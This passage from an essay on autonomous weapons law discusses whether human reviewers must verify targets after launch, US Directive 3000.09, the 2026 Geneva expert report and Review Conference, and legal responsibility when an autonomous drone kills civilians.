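This is a convincing account of when the duty ends, but it does not by itself require a human reviewer. After launch, either a reviewer or the weapon could complete the verification, the weapon by matching its sensor data to the commander's description. Whether the weapon may lawfully do this depends on whether matching is a factual step or a legal judgement. For a tank it looks mostly factual, because the commander has already decided that enemy tanks are lawful targets. For a civilian truck that soldiers may have borrowed, the weapon would have to determine how people are using the truck, which is very close to the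 legal question itself. The case for requiring a human reviewer is therefore much stronger for the truck than for the tank.

The law on these assessments is not settled. Sari cites a 2021 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that left open how far in advance people may make them, how long they stay valid and whether anyone must update them after launch. Six days before the final Geneva session on these weapons, he published a shorter version of his argument for a wider audience in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

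### The American directive

The United States is more willing to let people rely on the weapon. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it called such reliance the most important issue that autonomy raises and declined to define autonomous weapons by how sophisticated their software is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that American policy does not prohibit developing or using them.

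The main policy, Directive 3000.09 (current version January 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and American officials say human judgement can include decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who sends out the drone with a target list, a map square and a time limit may therefore have exercised enough judgement.

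The directive is more specific about the machine. Testing must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Engineers could partly prove that the software meets this last requirement, which is a form of escalation. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exemptions include some supervised systems that defend ships and bases.

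Trumbull thinks the directive is a good answer to the uncertainty he describes, because a commander can restrict when and where a weapon operates only if designers have built in the controls. He is right about the controls, but how well the directive works also depends heavily on what officials accept as "appropriate".

### What the Geneva experts agreed

States negotiate on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties and works by consensus. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, its group of governmental experts adopted a final report dated 4 September 2026. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding. The chair presented it to governments the following week, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of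 the High Contracting Parties*. He said it contains a working description of these weapons, statements on how IHL applies, related prohibitions, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

**Human judgement and control.** The earlier wording was changed to "control and human judgment", where "human" modifies only "judgment". Human Rights Watch had urged delegates to apply it to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

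Türkiye put a narrower reading on record on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. Türkiye's interpretation does not bind other governments, but the text does not appear to contradict it. An army that approves each nomination and one that only sets limits before launch could both claim to comply.

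**Effects that people can anticipate and limit.** The December draft would have prohibited the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL, so some version of this rule probably survived. The chair also described a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

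That wording is weaker than it may look. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair explained a late change from ensuring that people understand to ensuring that they can understand. He said the reason was that understanding is difficult to ensure. An army could arguably meet the new version by writing a clear manual, even if the reviewer had never read it.

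**Testing and automation bias.** Under the December draft, states were to test weapons with realistic simulations, train operators, and take steps against automation bias and unintended bias in data. According to a United Nations transcript, a delegation supported the provisions on both kinds of bias during the final session. The provisions on testing and automation bias probably remained, since Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions and the chair spoke of a broad range of measures to reduce risk. However, Human Rights Watch reports that references to design and development disappeared. If the testing measures did remain, they may therefore do little to address the years in which developers make most of their choices about data.

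**Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability** were not in the December draft. A later draft included them, but Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed all four. On 3 September the chair had defended a paragraph, probably this one, whose terms some delegations did not accept as established concepts in IHL. He had added explanations of what the terms required, but this compromise lasted less than two days.

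Deleting traceability probably matters most for human review. Without records of what the machine displayed and what the reviewer did, nobody can easily check whether the review was real. Losing explainability may matter less for now, since researchers have no agreed way to measure it. States can still require all four in their own rules.

The chair also cut a paragraph from the December draft under which states would refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he feared "should" would weaken existing duties. Human Rights Watch says the text also lost its reference to ethics and now covers only IHL instead of all international law, although the chair's summary refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict". Türkiye added that nothing in the text should oblige states to share source code or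 training data, which would make it hard for outsiders to check a claim that a weapon is certified.

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The Straits Times reports that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgement in particular. The references to development are ironic because Washington's own Directive 3000.09 applies to design, development and testing as well as use, as the annotated edition by CNAS (2023), an American think tank, shows.

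According to a commentary listed by the Lieber Institute, the report does little more than repeat existing IHL, which seems broadly fair. Still, governments that disagree about much else now share a description of these weapons and a statement that lawful use requires human judgement. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result fell well below its expectations but gave negotiators a solid basis.

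### The Review Conference of November 2026

Governments met again from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* explains that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

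Anews reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. However, any single government can block it.

KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States arrived with a proposal to spend five years discussing optional guidelines. By comparison, the two-year mandate is a concession on time, and possibly on legal form.

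Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its procedural objections forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. In September it had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control matters, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. That position would let a government approve its own certification and review arrangements without any common standard.

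*Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while Israel joined the United States and Russia in opposition. In October, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiations. Neither level of support was enough under the consensus rule.

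The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year and said it regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, prohibit unpredictable ones and restrict the rest. In a working paper for the final expert session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed allowing autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. An autonomous drone could then look for tanks but not for civilian trucks that soldiers might be using. This would remove many of the hardest judgements about how an object is being used, and it fits Sari's analysis because less of the legal assessment would remain after launch. Attacking a tank on a city street would still raise the question of proportionality.

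Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments negotiated a treaty on anti-personnel mines this way in the 1990s, but the United States and Russia never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise set strong rules that do not bind some of the main producers.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

Suppose the drone attacks the baker's truck and kills the family after its software passed its trials, a robustness certificate covered the image and a reviewer pressed "approve". The deaths alone do not make the attack unlawful, and if everyone took all feasible precautions and judged reasonably, nobody may have broken the law. But if a second camera clearly showed the mattresses and nobody checked its footage because the army had told reviewers to clear each case in ten seconds, the army probably failed to take a feasible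 precaution.

Responsibility falls first on the state. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. This applies whether the mistake began with the recogniser, the reviewer or the officer who set the pace, and the state cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to a certificate or a supplier. In practice, relatives may have great difficulty bringing a claim themselves.

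Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told KPBS that commanders remain responsible for making sure that force is lawful, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable. But a breach of that duty is not always a crime. To prove the war crime of attacking civilians, prosecutors generally have to show intent, and courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough. A commander who ordered ten-second reviews to save time might face discipline or dismissal without having committed a war crime. A commander who knew that the recogniser regularly mistook family vehicles for military trucks, and deployed it anyway, would face much greater legal risk.

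A reviewer's legal position depends partly on whether they made a decision. Article 57 binds those who "plan or decide upon an attack", which arguably includes a reviewer with the time, information and authority to refuse. A reviewer who only had to confirm that a picture matched its label has a better argument that the decision was made elsewhere. But a reviewer who saw a family in the picture and approved the attack anyway could be guilty of a war crime, regardless of any certification shown on the screen.

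Officials who approved the weapon are less directly involved in the attack. If they never carried out an Article 36 review, the state has breached its duty to conduct one, but the treaty does not make their omission a war crime. An official who hid bad test results could face charges under national law. A supplier that misreported the weapon's accuracy might face a civil or criminal case, subject to any immunity the government has granted it.

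The documents supporting a system's certification could help either side in court. Test results from similar roads would support a commander's claim that relying on the recogniser was reasonable. If the same results showed poor performance in snow, and the attack took place in snow, they would be evidence against the commander. A robustness certificate would help much less, because it shows only that the label was stable.

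The December draft from Geneva stated that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. It also called for understandable displays, training, and effective ways to investigate incidents. The chair's summary confirms that the adopted text includes measures on responsibility and accountability. Investigators will still need evidence, however. If the drone destroyed its recording and no log shows what the reviewer saw, they may be able to establish that the state is responsible but not to charge anyone.
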